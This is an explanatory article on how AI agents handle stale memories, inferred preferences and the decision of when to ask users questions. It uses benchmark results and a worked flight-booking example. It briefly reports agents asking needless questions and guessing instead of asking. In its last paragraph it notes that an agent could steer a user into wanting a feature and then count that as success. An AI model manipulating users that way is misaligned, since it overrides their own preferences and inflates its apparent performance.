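An inference that was right when the agent made it can become wrong later. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice this when the user never says so directly. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but an agent planning this week's commute should not suggest the bike.

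They wrote 400 such scenarios, hid each among unrelated conversations and asked three kinds of question. A direct question asked whether the old belief still held. A misleading question assumed that it did, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. An ordinary request, such as planning a commute, depended on the change without mentioning it.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 got 15.7% right. When both messages were about the same thing, such as the user's home city, Gemini got 92% of the direct questions right, but 71% of the ordinary requests and 30% of the misleading questions. When it had to work out an indirect effect, as with the leg and the bike, the figures fell to 69%, 55% and 14%. Newer models may do better. Every scenario contained an outdated memory, so the test doesn't measure how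 often a model discards a memory that is still accurate.

Retrieving the newer information was often not enough to answer correctly. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a system that stores and retrieves memories for a model. Even when it had retrieved the newer information, it failed 99.0% of the misleading questions.

An outdated memory can be worse than none. *TEPA* (2026) tested agents on users whose preferences had completely reversed. An agent that kept adding new preferences without removing old ones succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. Following the latest entry when entries conflicted helped, but agents that did this still did worse than the agent with no memory.

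### Dating, scoping and overriding an inferred preference

An agent should date an inferred preference by when the user did what supports it, not by when the agent inferred it. In *StaleBench* (2026), when a memory held an old and a new version of the same fact, a search based on similar wording alone returned the old one 53% of the time, because both matched the question about equally well. Sorting the best matches by date puts the new version first.

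An agent can't tell from a memory's age alone whether it is still accurate, because a user can break a leg the day after buying a bike. When an agent learns that a user has moved, changed jobs or been injured, it should recheck every memory that depended on the old situation.

The agent should also record the situation in which it observed the preference, because an inferred preference is only an assumption in any other situation. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "cross-domain leakage" for cases where a memory from one area of life inappropriately influences an answer about another. Some preferences do transfer. According to *MemoryCD* (2026), purchases of electronics helped models personalise suggestions for home and kitchen products, probably because brand and durability matter for both, while the same people's history with books added little. Even a single domain may be too broad, since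 a person can want different things from a work trip and a family trip.

If two entries conflict, what the user says about the current task comes first, then what they said before, then what the agent inferred from their behaviour. Between two statements about the same thing, the newer one wins. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how assistants use memory, scores answers by that rule. There are two complications:

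- A request may itself rest on an outdated fact. If a user asks for "the usual hotel near the office" and the office has moved, the agent should mention the move before booking.
- Recent behaviour may contradict an older statement. If a user once ruled out budget airlines but has since booked three of them, the agent should mark the preference as unknown.

When a user withdraws a preference, the agent should keep the entry but mark it as withdrawn and stop using it. *HabitusMem* (2026) gives an example in which several answer options rephrase a withdrawn preference. An agent that had deleted the preference could not recognise that those options restate it, and an agent that had kept it without a label might choose one of them.

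Chao and colleagues built a prototype that applies such labels as new information arrives, then keeps, retires or replaces each affected memory or marks it as unresolved. With the same underlying model, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly because of gains on the direct and misleading questions. On ordinary requests, which are closest to what a booking agent handles, the prototype scored only 32% when both messages concerned the same thing and 43% when there was a knock-on effect. An agent should therefore check the labels again when it makes its choice, not just when it updates its memory.

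### The record for Maya's request

Suppose Maya writes, "Book me a flight to Lisbon for the wedding on Saturday at 15:00." The agent can see her calendar, which contains the wedding and has nothing on Friday, and her past bookings, which include three work trips in 2025 on the cheapest available fare. Before searching, it writes:

| Entry | Type | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wedding is in Lisbon on Saturday at 15:00 | Fact | Request and calendar | Confirmed |
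| Attend the wedding | Goal | Request | Confirmed |
| Land early enough to reach the ceremony by 15:00 on Saturday | Requirement | Follows from the goal | Confirmed, but the latest safe landing time depends on the venue |
| Prefers cheaper fares | Inferred preference | Three work trips in 2025 | Weak for a family trip |
| Wants an aisle seat | Assumption | None | Can be changed later |
| Whether her family expects her at a dinner in Lisbon on Friday at 20:00 | Possible requirement | None; the blank calendar doesn't settle it | Unknown |
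| Travel time from the airport to the venue | Fact needed for the requirement | None yet | Unknown |
| Departure airport, return date and highest acceptable price | Possible requirements | None yet | Unknown |

The agent can include that row without having heard about a dinner. Weddings often come with family events the evening before, so the agent should raise the possibility in the last step of the procedure. Once Maya answers, the agent can make the row a requirement or a preference, or remove it.

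Maya's history of buying cheap fares doesn't show whether she is free on Friday, so the agent can't use it to fill that row. The agent can look up the travel time to the venue once it knows the address, but only Maya or someone in her family can tell it about the dinner.

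## Deciding whether and when to ask the user

Maya's record has more gaps than she would want to be asked about. If the agent asks about them all, she might as well book the flight herself, so the agent has to work out which answers are worth interrupting her for.

### The value-of-information rule

Decision theorists have had a rule for this since the 1960s. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before deciding, and a question is worth asking if that improvement is greater than the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the rule into a procedure for agents built on language models:

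1. The agent lists the possible states of the user, θ, such as "has a dinner on Friday" and "has no dinner". It gives each a probability b(θ), and these probabilities together are its beliefs, b.
2. For each action a that it could take now, it works out the expected utility, where U(θ, a) is how good the action would be for the user if θ were true: EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summed over every θ.
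3. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best action: V(b) = max EU(a | b).
4. For each question q, it imagines each possible answer y, updates its beliefs to b_y and finds the best action under them. It then averages the results by how likely each answer is: V_post(b, q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y), summed over every y.
5. The difference is the value of the question, VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b). Subtracting the cost of asking, c, gives the net value.
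6. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it, updates its beliefs and starts again from step 2. If no question does, or the agent has used up its allowance of questions, it takes the best action.

The language model supplies most of these quantities. It proposes a few questions, estimates the probabilities and predicts how a user in each state would answer. The program gets b_y by adding an imagined answer to the conversation and having the model estimate the probabilities again. The questions are multiple-choice or yes/no, so the agent can go through every possible answer.

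An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. If every affordable flight landed on Friday at noon, Maya's dinner plans wouldn't affect the booking, so asking about them would waste her time. However, the procedure evaluates questions one at a time, so it can miss a pair of questions whose answers would change the choice only in combination.

### Whether to ask Maya about Friday

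Suppose Flight A is worth $300 to Maya, after subtracting the fare, if there is no dinner. If there is one, the flight is worth minus $400, because she would either miss the dinner or lose the ticket. Flight B is worth $200 in both cases. She would pay $5 to avoid answering a question.

If the chance of a dinner is 40%, Flight A has an expected value of 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 400 = $20, so an agent that didn't ask would choose Flight B at $200. If it asks, it can book Flight B when there is a dinner and Flight A when there isn't. That gives 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 300 = $260, so the answer is worth $60. The same calculation for smaller chances gives:

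| Chance of a dinner | Best choice without asking | Value of acting now | Expected value after an answer | Value of the answer | After the $5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Flight B | $200 | $260 | $60 | $55 |
| 2% | Flight A | $286 | $298 | $12 | $7 |
| 0.5% | Flight A | $296.50 | $299.50 | $3 | −$2 |

At 2% the agent is nearly sure that Maya is free, and it should still ask. At 0.5% it should book Flight A.

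While Flight A is the better bet, asking could save Maya from a $600 mistake, because if there is a dinner, Flight A is worth minus $400 to her and Flight B is worth $200. The answer is therefore worth $600 times the chance of a dinner, which exceeds the $5 cost of asking once that chance is above about 0.8%. Flight B becomes the better bet when the chance passes one in seven, but asking could still save her $100 if there is no dinner. The agent should keep asking until the chance of a dinner reaches 95%, when the expected saving falls to $5.

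A refundable ticket raises the lower threshold considerably. Suppose Flight A costs the same but Maya can cancel it, and that switching to Flight B later would cost her $50 in trouble and a higher fare. Booking Flight A when there is a dinner is then worth $150. The mistake costs $50 instead of $600, so the agent needs to ask only if the chance of a dinner is above 10%. Maya's answer is worth $1 if that chance is 2%, and $20 if it is 40%. Being able to cancel helps only if Maya notices the clash in time, so the agent has to tell her what it assumed.

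The 0.5% case is hard to reconcile with the principle that an agent should ask before relying on an assumption if the user could not easily undo the result. But Maya's blank calendar does not justify such a low figure. Without something like a message from her saying that everyone arrives on Saturday, the agent would only be assuming the 0.5%.

The dollar values are also estimates, but they don't have to be very accurate, because the decision often stays the same across a wide range. If there is a 40% chance of a dinner, the agent should ask Maya even if the question cost her $50.

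### Testing the rule against simpler ones

Dong and colleagues tested their procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of them models from 2025, on three kinds of task:

- In a version of 20 Questions, the model identified one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or diagnosed a patient with one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. The patients' answers came from real conversations with doctors.
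- In the flight task, the model saw which flights a user had picked in five earlier rounds and predicted which of three new ones they would prefer.
- In the shopping task, the researchers removed details from each request, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" became "buy a t-shirt". Another model scored the purchase from 0 to 1 against the product the user was meant to want.

The value-of-information rule was compared with four alternatives: never asking, letting the model decide when to stop asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores after a deduction for each question, first of 0.01 and then of 0.05. In the first task, the totals correspond to ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the highest possible score is 20.

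| Rule | 20 Questions and diagnosis | Flights | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Let the model decide | 10.26 / 2.89 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.52 |
| Best fixed number of questions | 14.40 / 8.30 | 0.32 / 0.22 | 0.59 / 0.51 |
| Best confidence threshold | 11.49 / 7.84 | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.60 / 0.53 |
| Value of information | 14.14 / 9.07 | 0.35 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.52 |

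The comparison favors the fixed-number and threshold rules, because the table shows their best setting for each task and cost, which a real agent would have to guess in advance. On flights, GPT-4.1 did as well after about 1.5 questions with the value-of-information rule as it did after a fixed four.

The rule didn't always score highest. Asking a fixed 20 questions did slightly better on the guessing games when the penalty per question was low, and never asking beat every other rule in shopping when the penalty was higher. Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but they seem to have counted several small deficits as matches.

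Gemini also played the guessing games with five different penalties for asking questions. The rule beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05, but trailed it by 0.90 at 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20. At the highest penalty, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the agent still asked questions. A correct calculation would have stopped it, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

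The number of questions an agent should ask depends on the task. Scores rise with the first few questions, then fall as the burden of extra questions adds up. An agent that always asks the same number is easy to build and for users to predict, but it will ask too many questions about a lunch order or too few about a wedding trip.

A confidence threshold adapts to how much the agent knows but not to how serious a mistake would be. In one pair of games, the researchers compared a 90% threshold with the value-of-information rule. In the animal game, the model following the rule stopped after eight questions with the right answer, alpaca, at 55% confidence. With the threshold, it would have continued to question 17 and given the same answer. In the diagnosis game, the model reached the threshold after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. Following the rule, it asked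 four more questions and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

The same threshold would lead to poor decisions for Maya. An agent that was 90% sure she had no dinner plans would book Flight A, for an expected value of $230, even though asking first would have an expected value of $285 after subtracting the cost of the question. If it were only 60% sure she wanted an aisle seat, it would ask her, even though she could change seats later for free.

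Training a model to ask informative questions also leaves out the stakes. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to interject with questions while an agent handled retail and airline requests. They rewarded it for how much each answer raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal. Training produced fewer and better questions. The small model interjected 4.2 times per task before training and 1.3 times after, while the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. With no questions at all, the agent completed 15.4%. But if Maya is equally likely to want an aisle or a window seat, and equally likely to have a dinner or not, both answers remove the same amount of uncertainty, even though only the one about the dinner matters much to her.

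### When the agent's probabilities are wrong

The main weakness of the value-of-information rule is that it relies on the model's own probabilities. A model is well calibrated if things it assigns an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Dong and colleagues found that their models were reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diagnoses.

For Maya, underestimating the chance of a dinner is much more expensive than overestimating it. If the agent puts the chance at 0.5% when it is really 40%, it books Flight A without asking and loses her $235 in expected value. If it puts the chance at 40% when it is really 0.5%, it asks an unnecessary question, which costs her $2. An agent that doubts its own estimate should therefore ask when the possible loss from not asking is large.

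Researchers can also correct the probabilities before the agent uses them. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, did this for Qwen3-8B, a small model that had to either answer a factual question from memory or accept a penalty for looking it up. They prompted the model for confidence scores, compared these with how often its answers were right, and fitted a curve to convert confidence into expected accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.618 to 0.029.

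The model could also use good probabilities once it had them. In a puzzle where one of three boxes contains a prize and checking a box reduces the prize's value, it followed the best strategy 94% of the time when the researchers gave it the probabilities and 23% when they didn't. The benefit was much smaller on the factual questions, where the average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. Ding and colleagues tested the method on looking things up and reading files, so we don't yet know whether it helps with asking people questions.

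A booking agent would need records to make the same correction. If it had estimated a 2% chance of a Friday event for each of several hundred wedding guests, and 30% of them turned out to have one, it should treat its 2% estimates as 30%. But the agent mostly learns the truth by asking, so it collects the least evidence about the cases where it is most confident. It could occasionally ask in those cases too, although a few users would then get an unnecessary question.

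An agent's confidence estimates may need separate corrections at different stages of a long task, such as before it starts searching and just before it pays. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

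### When to ask during a task

An answer can lose value while the agent works, because the agent may already have done things that depend on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0) × (1 − C_d(t))

Here d is the type of missing information, t is the point the agent has reached, and C_d(t) is the share of its actions so far that depended on that information. If half of those actions depended on a wrong guess, the user's answer is worth at most half what it would have been worth at the start.

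To measure the loss, the researchers took 84 tasks with a missing detail and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The agents could not ask for the detail. It arrived in a message from the user, like "by the way, please give me the result in CSV format". For comparison, the agents also did each task with the detail included from the start and without it. The experiment included more than 6,000 runs, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one set of tasks, DeepSeek V3.2.

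The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the request left out the result the user wanted, and "input" means it left out where to find the data. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use software tools, SWE-Bench Pro contains repairs to real code, and TheAgentCompany contains office work at a simulated firm.

| Tasks and missing detail | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | From the start |
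|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 19% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 29% |

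The benefit of clarifying the goal fell most sharply on MCP-Atlas. An early answer worked almost as well as a complete request, but most of the benefit was gone 30% of the way through the task. In one task, the user wanted data formatted for a spreadsheet, but the models used a different format. Models that learned this halfway through had to discard three to five actions. Missing inputs did less damage because an agent can often find the right data itself.

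Gulati and colleagues' separate curves don't support their general conclusion that any answer arriving after the midpoint of a task leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The clearest harm was on MCP-Atlas, where agents that received a missing input 90% of the way through succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that never received it, a gap of about two cases in 28. On the same tasks, late answers about the goal merely stopped helping. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about goals, inputs and constraints (missing rules or limits) still helped at 90%. On TheAgentCompany, success barely changed whenever answers about the goal arrived, and late answers about inputs were slightly better than none.

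An agent that notices a gap late should therefore still ask if it hasn't yet taken the irreversible step. For a booking, most of the commitment comes at payment, so asking Maya one step earlier could still spare her the $600 mistake.

An agent can also use the formula to decide what to do before asking. Searching for both Friday and Saturday flights is useful whatever Maya says about the dinner, so it doesn't reduce the value of her answer, and the results may show that the question is unnecessary. But if the agent picks Flight A and then books a Saturday transfer and a hotel from Saturday night, all of those choices depend on a guess. It should ask about Friday as soon as it sees that the answer would change the flight. It can ask for her passport number later, when the airline needs it.

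The same researchers also measured when models ask questions if the timing is left to them. Three models each did 100 sessions of office tasks that lacked some information. The models had a tool for asking the user and were warned that details might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through.

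Those first questions seem late for missing goals, although GPT-5.2 asked early enough, on average, for missing inputs. However, the evidence on when to ask comes mostly from MCP-Atlas, and these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where timing made little difference. Every task had something missing, so asking in half of them isn't necessarily too much, although Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude 11%, which may reflect the quality of their questions or other differences between the models.

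### Asking too little and asking too much

To tell whether an agent asks too much, researchers need to know which of its questions were necessary. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agent can read a history of 3,051 past activities by the phone's fictional owner. Every detail missing from a request either can be inferred from this history or is known only to the owner. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can infer the restaurant from the history but has to ask for the time and the number of people. Another model plays the owner and answers only what the agent asks.

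The seven agents tested asked for too little of the information they needed, and between 23% and 40% of their requests were unnecessary. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven, requested 44.2% of the details that only the owner knew, while the others requested between 10.6% and 25.7%. It carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got every detail right in only 47.7% of tasks. It was correct on 76.3% of the details it could infer and 51.3% of those it had to ask about.

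Ning and colleagues examined the failures of two agents and found two ways that they failed to ask a necessary question. Sometimes the agent didn't notice that it had a decision to make. For example, an agent booking a round trip for "a few days coming up" accepted the dates that the app had already filled in. In other cases, the agent noticed that information was missing but guessed. One agent booking a car for a ride "with friends" assumed there were at most four people, when there were five. Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning often included the question "should I ask?" before it guessed. The value-of-information rule can help an agent choose between asking and guessing, but only for decisions that the agent has noticed.

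Giving the agents more history didn't solve this. With the 50 most relevant past events, Qwen3.8-27B got 63% of inferable details right, up from 35% with no history. But with the full history, it asked for only 21.2% of the details that only the owner knew, down from 33.6% with no history. An agent that has read three years of Maya's bookings may be less likely to ask about Friday, even though none of those bookings mentions it. The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when there was a visible obstacle, in this case that the owner's preferred option was unavailable.

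The researchers then added a step requiring the agent to look for gaps and ask about them before starting. They instructed it to skip any question the history could answer.

| | Claude Sonnet 5, usual | Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | Qwen3.8-27B, usual | Qwen3.8-27B, asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Share of owner-only details requested | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
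| Share of requests that were necessary | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Tasks with every detail right | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |

Both agents got more tasks right, but more than half of Claude Sonnet 5's requests were now unnecessary. Some of these may be less wasteful than they look. The test counts a question as unnecessary if the history contains the answer, but even the best agent got about a quarter of such details wrong, so confirming one before a non-refundable purchase could be worth a few seconds. But the simulated owner never gets annoyed or stops reading the questions, as a real one might.

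Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 5 asked 1.13 more questions per task and got 14.6 percentage points more tasks right. If each question costs the user $5, as in Maya's case, asking pays off when a mistake would cost at least $39. For Qwen3.8-27B the figure is about $34. A mistake about Maya's flight would cost far more than either amount, but a mistake in a lunch order usually costs less, so asking before every lunch order would waste more of the user's time than it saves.

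## Asking about preferences and checking the answers

An agent that decides to ask Maya something still has to choose how to ask. It can simply ask whether she is going to the Friday dinner, because she knows the answer. Asking about her return flight is harder if she has no commitments to get back for, because the choice then depends on how much she would pay for a shorter journey. She has probably never put a figure on that, and if the agent asks for one, she may make it up on the spot.

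### Four ways of asking

| Form | Example | What it reveals | What it costs Maya | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question about the goal | "What would make the trip home go well?" | Concerns the agent hadn't thought of | Thinking and typing | She leaves out what she takes for granted |
| Direct question about an attribute | "Does price or travel time matter more?" | Her view on one point | A few seconds | "Price" doesn't show how much extra time she would accept |
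| Choice between two options | "$200 in 11 hours, or $300 in 6?" | What she gives up to get something else | Comparing two flights | She may choose for another reason, such as the airline |
| Reaction to an example | "Would this 06:10 flight with one stop suit you?" | Objections that only a concrete case brings to mind | Reading about one flight | She may accept it without knowing that a better one exists |

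Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested open questions, yes/no questions and examples. In their approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model writes the questions and adapts them to each answer. Some of the 388 participants spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions. The topics were which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements on new cases. These conversations were often more informative than a paragraph participants wrote about their preferences or examples they labelled. Participants also said the questions took less effort and raised points they had not considered.

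Li and colleagues describe the aim as minimising a weighted sum:

α × (cost to the user) + β × (mismatch between the model's choices and the user's)

The weights α and β set how much each part matters. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough scale for the effort a question takes from the user, built for coding and research assistants. A low-effort question asks for something the user already has in mind. A medium-effort question makes the user think and then give up, and a high-effort one sends them off to look something up. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. Asking Maya what an hour of her time is worth would probably count as medium-effort. Showing her two flights gets the same information with less effort from her.

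Asking users broadly what they like may not reveal their requirements, because they will answer with things they enjoy. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) gives the example of a simulated user who avoids spicy food and wants restaurants in Mumbai. Two small models began by asking about cuisine, and the user named food they enjoy. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B followed up on the first answer instead, asking about regions of India, local dishes and festivals, and didn't learn that the user avoids spicy food until its fifth question.

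That is one conversation, and success across the benchmark ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, topic and number of hidden preferences. Still, it suggests that an agent should ask early about anything that would rule an option out. The agent should also ask what the user already has, since one agent, after a short interview, bought a person the same snowboard they already owned.

### Learning from a choice between two flights

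Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that Maya puts time before price. It shows her two return flights, a $200 one that takes 11 hours and a $300 one that takes 6. It estimates that people who put price first choose the cheaper flight 90% of the time, and that people who put time first choose it 20% of the time. Neither figure is 0% or 100% because people also care about other things, such as departure time.

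If Maya picks the $300 flight, Bayes' rule gives:

P(time first | dearer flight) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 89%

Odds are easier to use for further answers. The agent multiplies the odds of "time first" by 0.8/0.1, or 8, each time she chooses the more expensive flight, and by 0.2/0.9, or 2/9, each time she chooses the cheaper one. Suppose the agent now offers a similar pair, a 12-hour flight for $210 or a 7-hour flight for $310, and she chooses the cheaper one.

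| Maya's choices so far | Odds of time first | Chance of time first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Dearer | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Dearer, cheaper | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Dearer, cheaper, dearer | 128 to 9 | 93% |
| Dearer, cheaper, cheaper | 32 to 81 | 28% |

One conflicting answer undoes most of what the agent had learned. If it booked now, it would choose the shorter flight and be right 64% of the time. Asking about a third pair would raise that to 84%. Assuming again that each question costs Maya $5, the third is worth asking if the wrong flight would leave her more than about $26 worse off.

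The second question is harder to justify. At 89%, the agent would have favoured the shorter flight whichever way she answered, so the question could change the booking only if it led to a third question. The two extra questions are worth asking only if the wrong flight would cost her more than about $117. That is a lot for two flights $100 apart, but asking them makes more sense if the agent will reuse the answer on her next ten trips.

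The two choices conflict only if both pairs offer a similar trade-off. Here, the faster flight in each pair costs $100 more and saves five hours, or $20 per hour saved. If the faster flight in the second pair had saved only two hours for the same $100, Maya could have turned it down without contradicting herself, because she might value an hour at more than $20 but less than $50. An agent that only has the labels "time first" and "price first" would wrongly conclude that she can't decide. Once an agent knows roughly how much she values an hour, it should deliberately vary the price of each hour saved.

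The calculation also assumes that any mistakes in her answers to the two pairs are unrelated. If she tends to tap whichever flight comes first, both answers share the same error, so the agent should swap the order of the flights in the second pair. It should also use flights she could really book, since people find it easy to say they would pay an extra $100 when nobody will charge them.

### Training a model to ask in sequence

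An agent that needs several answers has to decide what to ask next. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model at Google to do this for films. They borrowed an idea from image generators that learn to restore a picture by watching noise destroy it:

1. A large model, Gemini 2.0, takes a written profile of someone's film tastes and splits it into labelled items, such as genres, directors and humour.
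2. It ranks the items from general to specific and writes questions that would reveal them.
3. A program deletes the answers one at a time, the most specific first, until the profile is empty.
4. A smaller model, Gemma 7B, learns the reverse. Given a partly filled profile, it has to produce the question that would recover the next item.

For the test, Gemma started with an empty profile and asked up to ten questions, which another model answered from the full profile. The researchers then used two standard scores, ROUGE and BLEU, to measure how closely the wording of the rebuilt profile matched the original. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. The trained model asked about genre and film era first, then directors and tone, and left special effects until late.

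The trained model also did better when its record included the questions it had asked as well as the answers, because it then repeated itself less. The untrained model did worse with the same record. It also stopped repeating itself, but its new questions weren't useful.

The scores measure how well the model recovers a profile, which may not help anyone find a better film. Language models, not people, wrote the profiles and played the users, and these simulated users never misremembered or changed their minds. The researchers also built the general-to-specific order into the training data, so the result doesn't show that this order suits real users best. An agent that books restaurants would need a different definition of "general". It should ask about dietary restrictions before cuisine because a restriction, though a narrow fact about a person, can rule out half the restaurants in a city.

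### Turning answers into written rules

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, studied what an agent should keep from such a conversation. Their system, CLIPR, turns a short dialogue into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", and uses the list for later choices. It works like this:

1. The system reads some sample tasks with their options but without the right answers. It looks for attributes on which the options differ and which the conversation hasn't settled, such as the temperature of a drink.
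2. It asks about those attributes until the model judges that it knows enough or runs out of questions.
3. It writes the rules and starts making choices, and the user accepts or corrects each one.
4. After the first few rounds, it considers asking again only when its accuracy falls well below its own average.
5. It adopts revised rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on choices the user has already judged.

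An agent can use the first step for any booking, to find the questions whose answers could change its choice.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR with 30 people aged 18 to 30, who answered up to five open questions about their preferences in the kitchen. Each participant also tried GATE, a system that kept the raw conversation instead of writing rules, and CIPHER, which learned from corrections. The test had 14 tasks like those the systems had prepared for and 41 that changed the setting or the objects.

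| Tasks | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| New | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

Hyk and Saisubramanian report that CLIPR had a statistically significant lead over both systems on familiar tasks, but only over CIPHER on new tasks. The written rules therefore had no clear advantage over the raw conversation on new tasks. When a simulated user answered consistently and more questions were allowed, GATE got every familiar task right and CLIPR got 94.6% right. Rules may help most when people give few or inconsistent answers, but the study didn't separate the effects of the two.

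Another advantage of written rules is that the user can read them. In the study, 29 of the 30 participants (96.7%) agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences. Yet the system made the wrong choice on about one familiar task in six. Some of those errors may come from the model misapplying good rules, but people can also approve a summary that is only nearly right. In an excerpt from the study, a participant wants no caffeine after 2 p.m., and the rule bans it after lunch. Someone skimming the list would probably miss the difference, even though the rule could exclude a coffee at 1.30 p.m. that the participant would accept.

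CLIPR's check on revised rules offers some protection against bad answers. When a simulated user deliberately contradicted their own preferences, CLIPR rejected 25 of the 33 changes it had drafted in response. But the check needs earlier choices that the user has judged. An agent buying one non-refundable ticket has none, and it can't get the money back if it learns afterwards that the choice was wrong. CLIPR also assumes that the user's preferences stay the same.

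### Preferences that form during the choice

Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and that the question affects which preference they form. Some of the evidence comes from experiments, published from 1971 onwards, in which he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a larger one. Many people chose the safer gamble but then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when naming a price and on the odds when choosing.

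If preferences work this way, Maya might say that an hour is worth $10 to her and then choose a flight that costs $20 more for each hour it saves, without being careless either time. The agent should give more weight to the choice between flights, because that is the decision she faces. But people already hold some preferences before the agent asks. Someone who has spent a night in an airport with a toddler knows what they think of long layovers. The agent has more reason to check its questions when the purchase is unfamiliar or Maya hesitates.

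Other preferences appear only when the user sees what is on offer. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on four situations, with 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks:

- The user has a firm preference but hasn't mentioned it, such as a shoe size.
- The user would like something but can do without it.
- Nothing on sale meets the preference, so the agent has to find out what the user would accept instead. For example, someone who wants strawberry protein powder might settle for vanilla.
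- The preference forms only when the agent mentions a feature, as when a runner hears about carbon-fibre plates in shoes and decides that they want them.

The five models tested date from 2024 and 2025. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met every preference in at most 29.1% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. The table gives its average score on each kind of preference in the tasks it completed with a standard prompt. A score of 1 means fully satisfied.

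| Preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to meet at first | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed during the task | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences slightly overstate the agents' performance, because an agent that misses one still gets partial credit. *ACCORD* describes preferences formed during the task as the hardest for every model in both settings. Its travel results don't support this, since three of the five models, including Claude, scored lower on impossible preferences with the standard prompt. The very low shopping score is also based on only about 35 preferences.

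The models did not consistently do better when a prompt made them decide before each step whether to raise an uncertainty with the user. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that the share of travel tasks it finished fell from 95.7% to 22.5%.

In this test, a program plays the user. Its script already contains the "new" preference, which it reveals when the agent mentions the right feature. The test can therefore measure whether agents bring up relevant features, but not how real preferences form. Real people can also be persuaded, so an agent that keeps mentioning carbon-fibre plates may make a user want them and then count meeting that want as a success.

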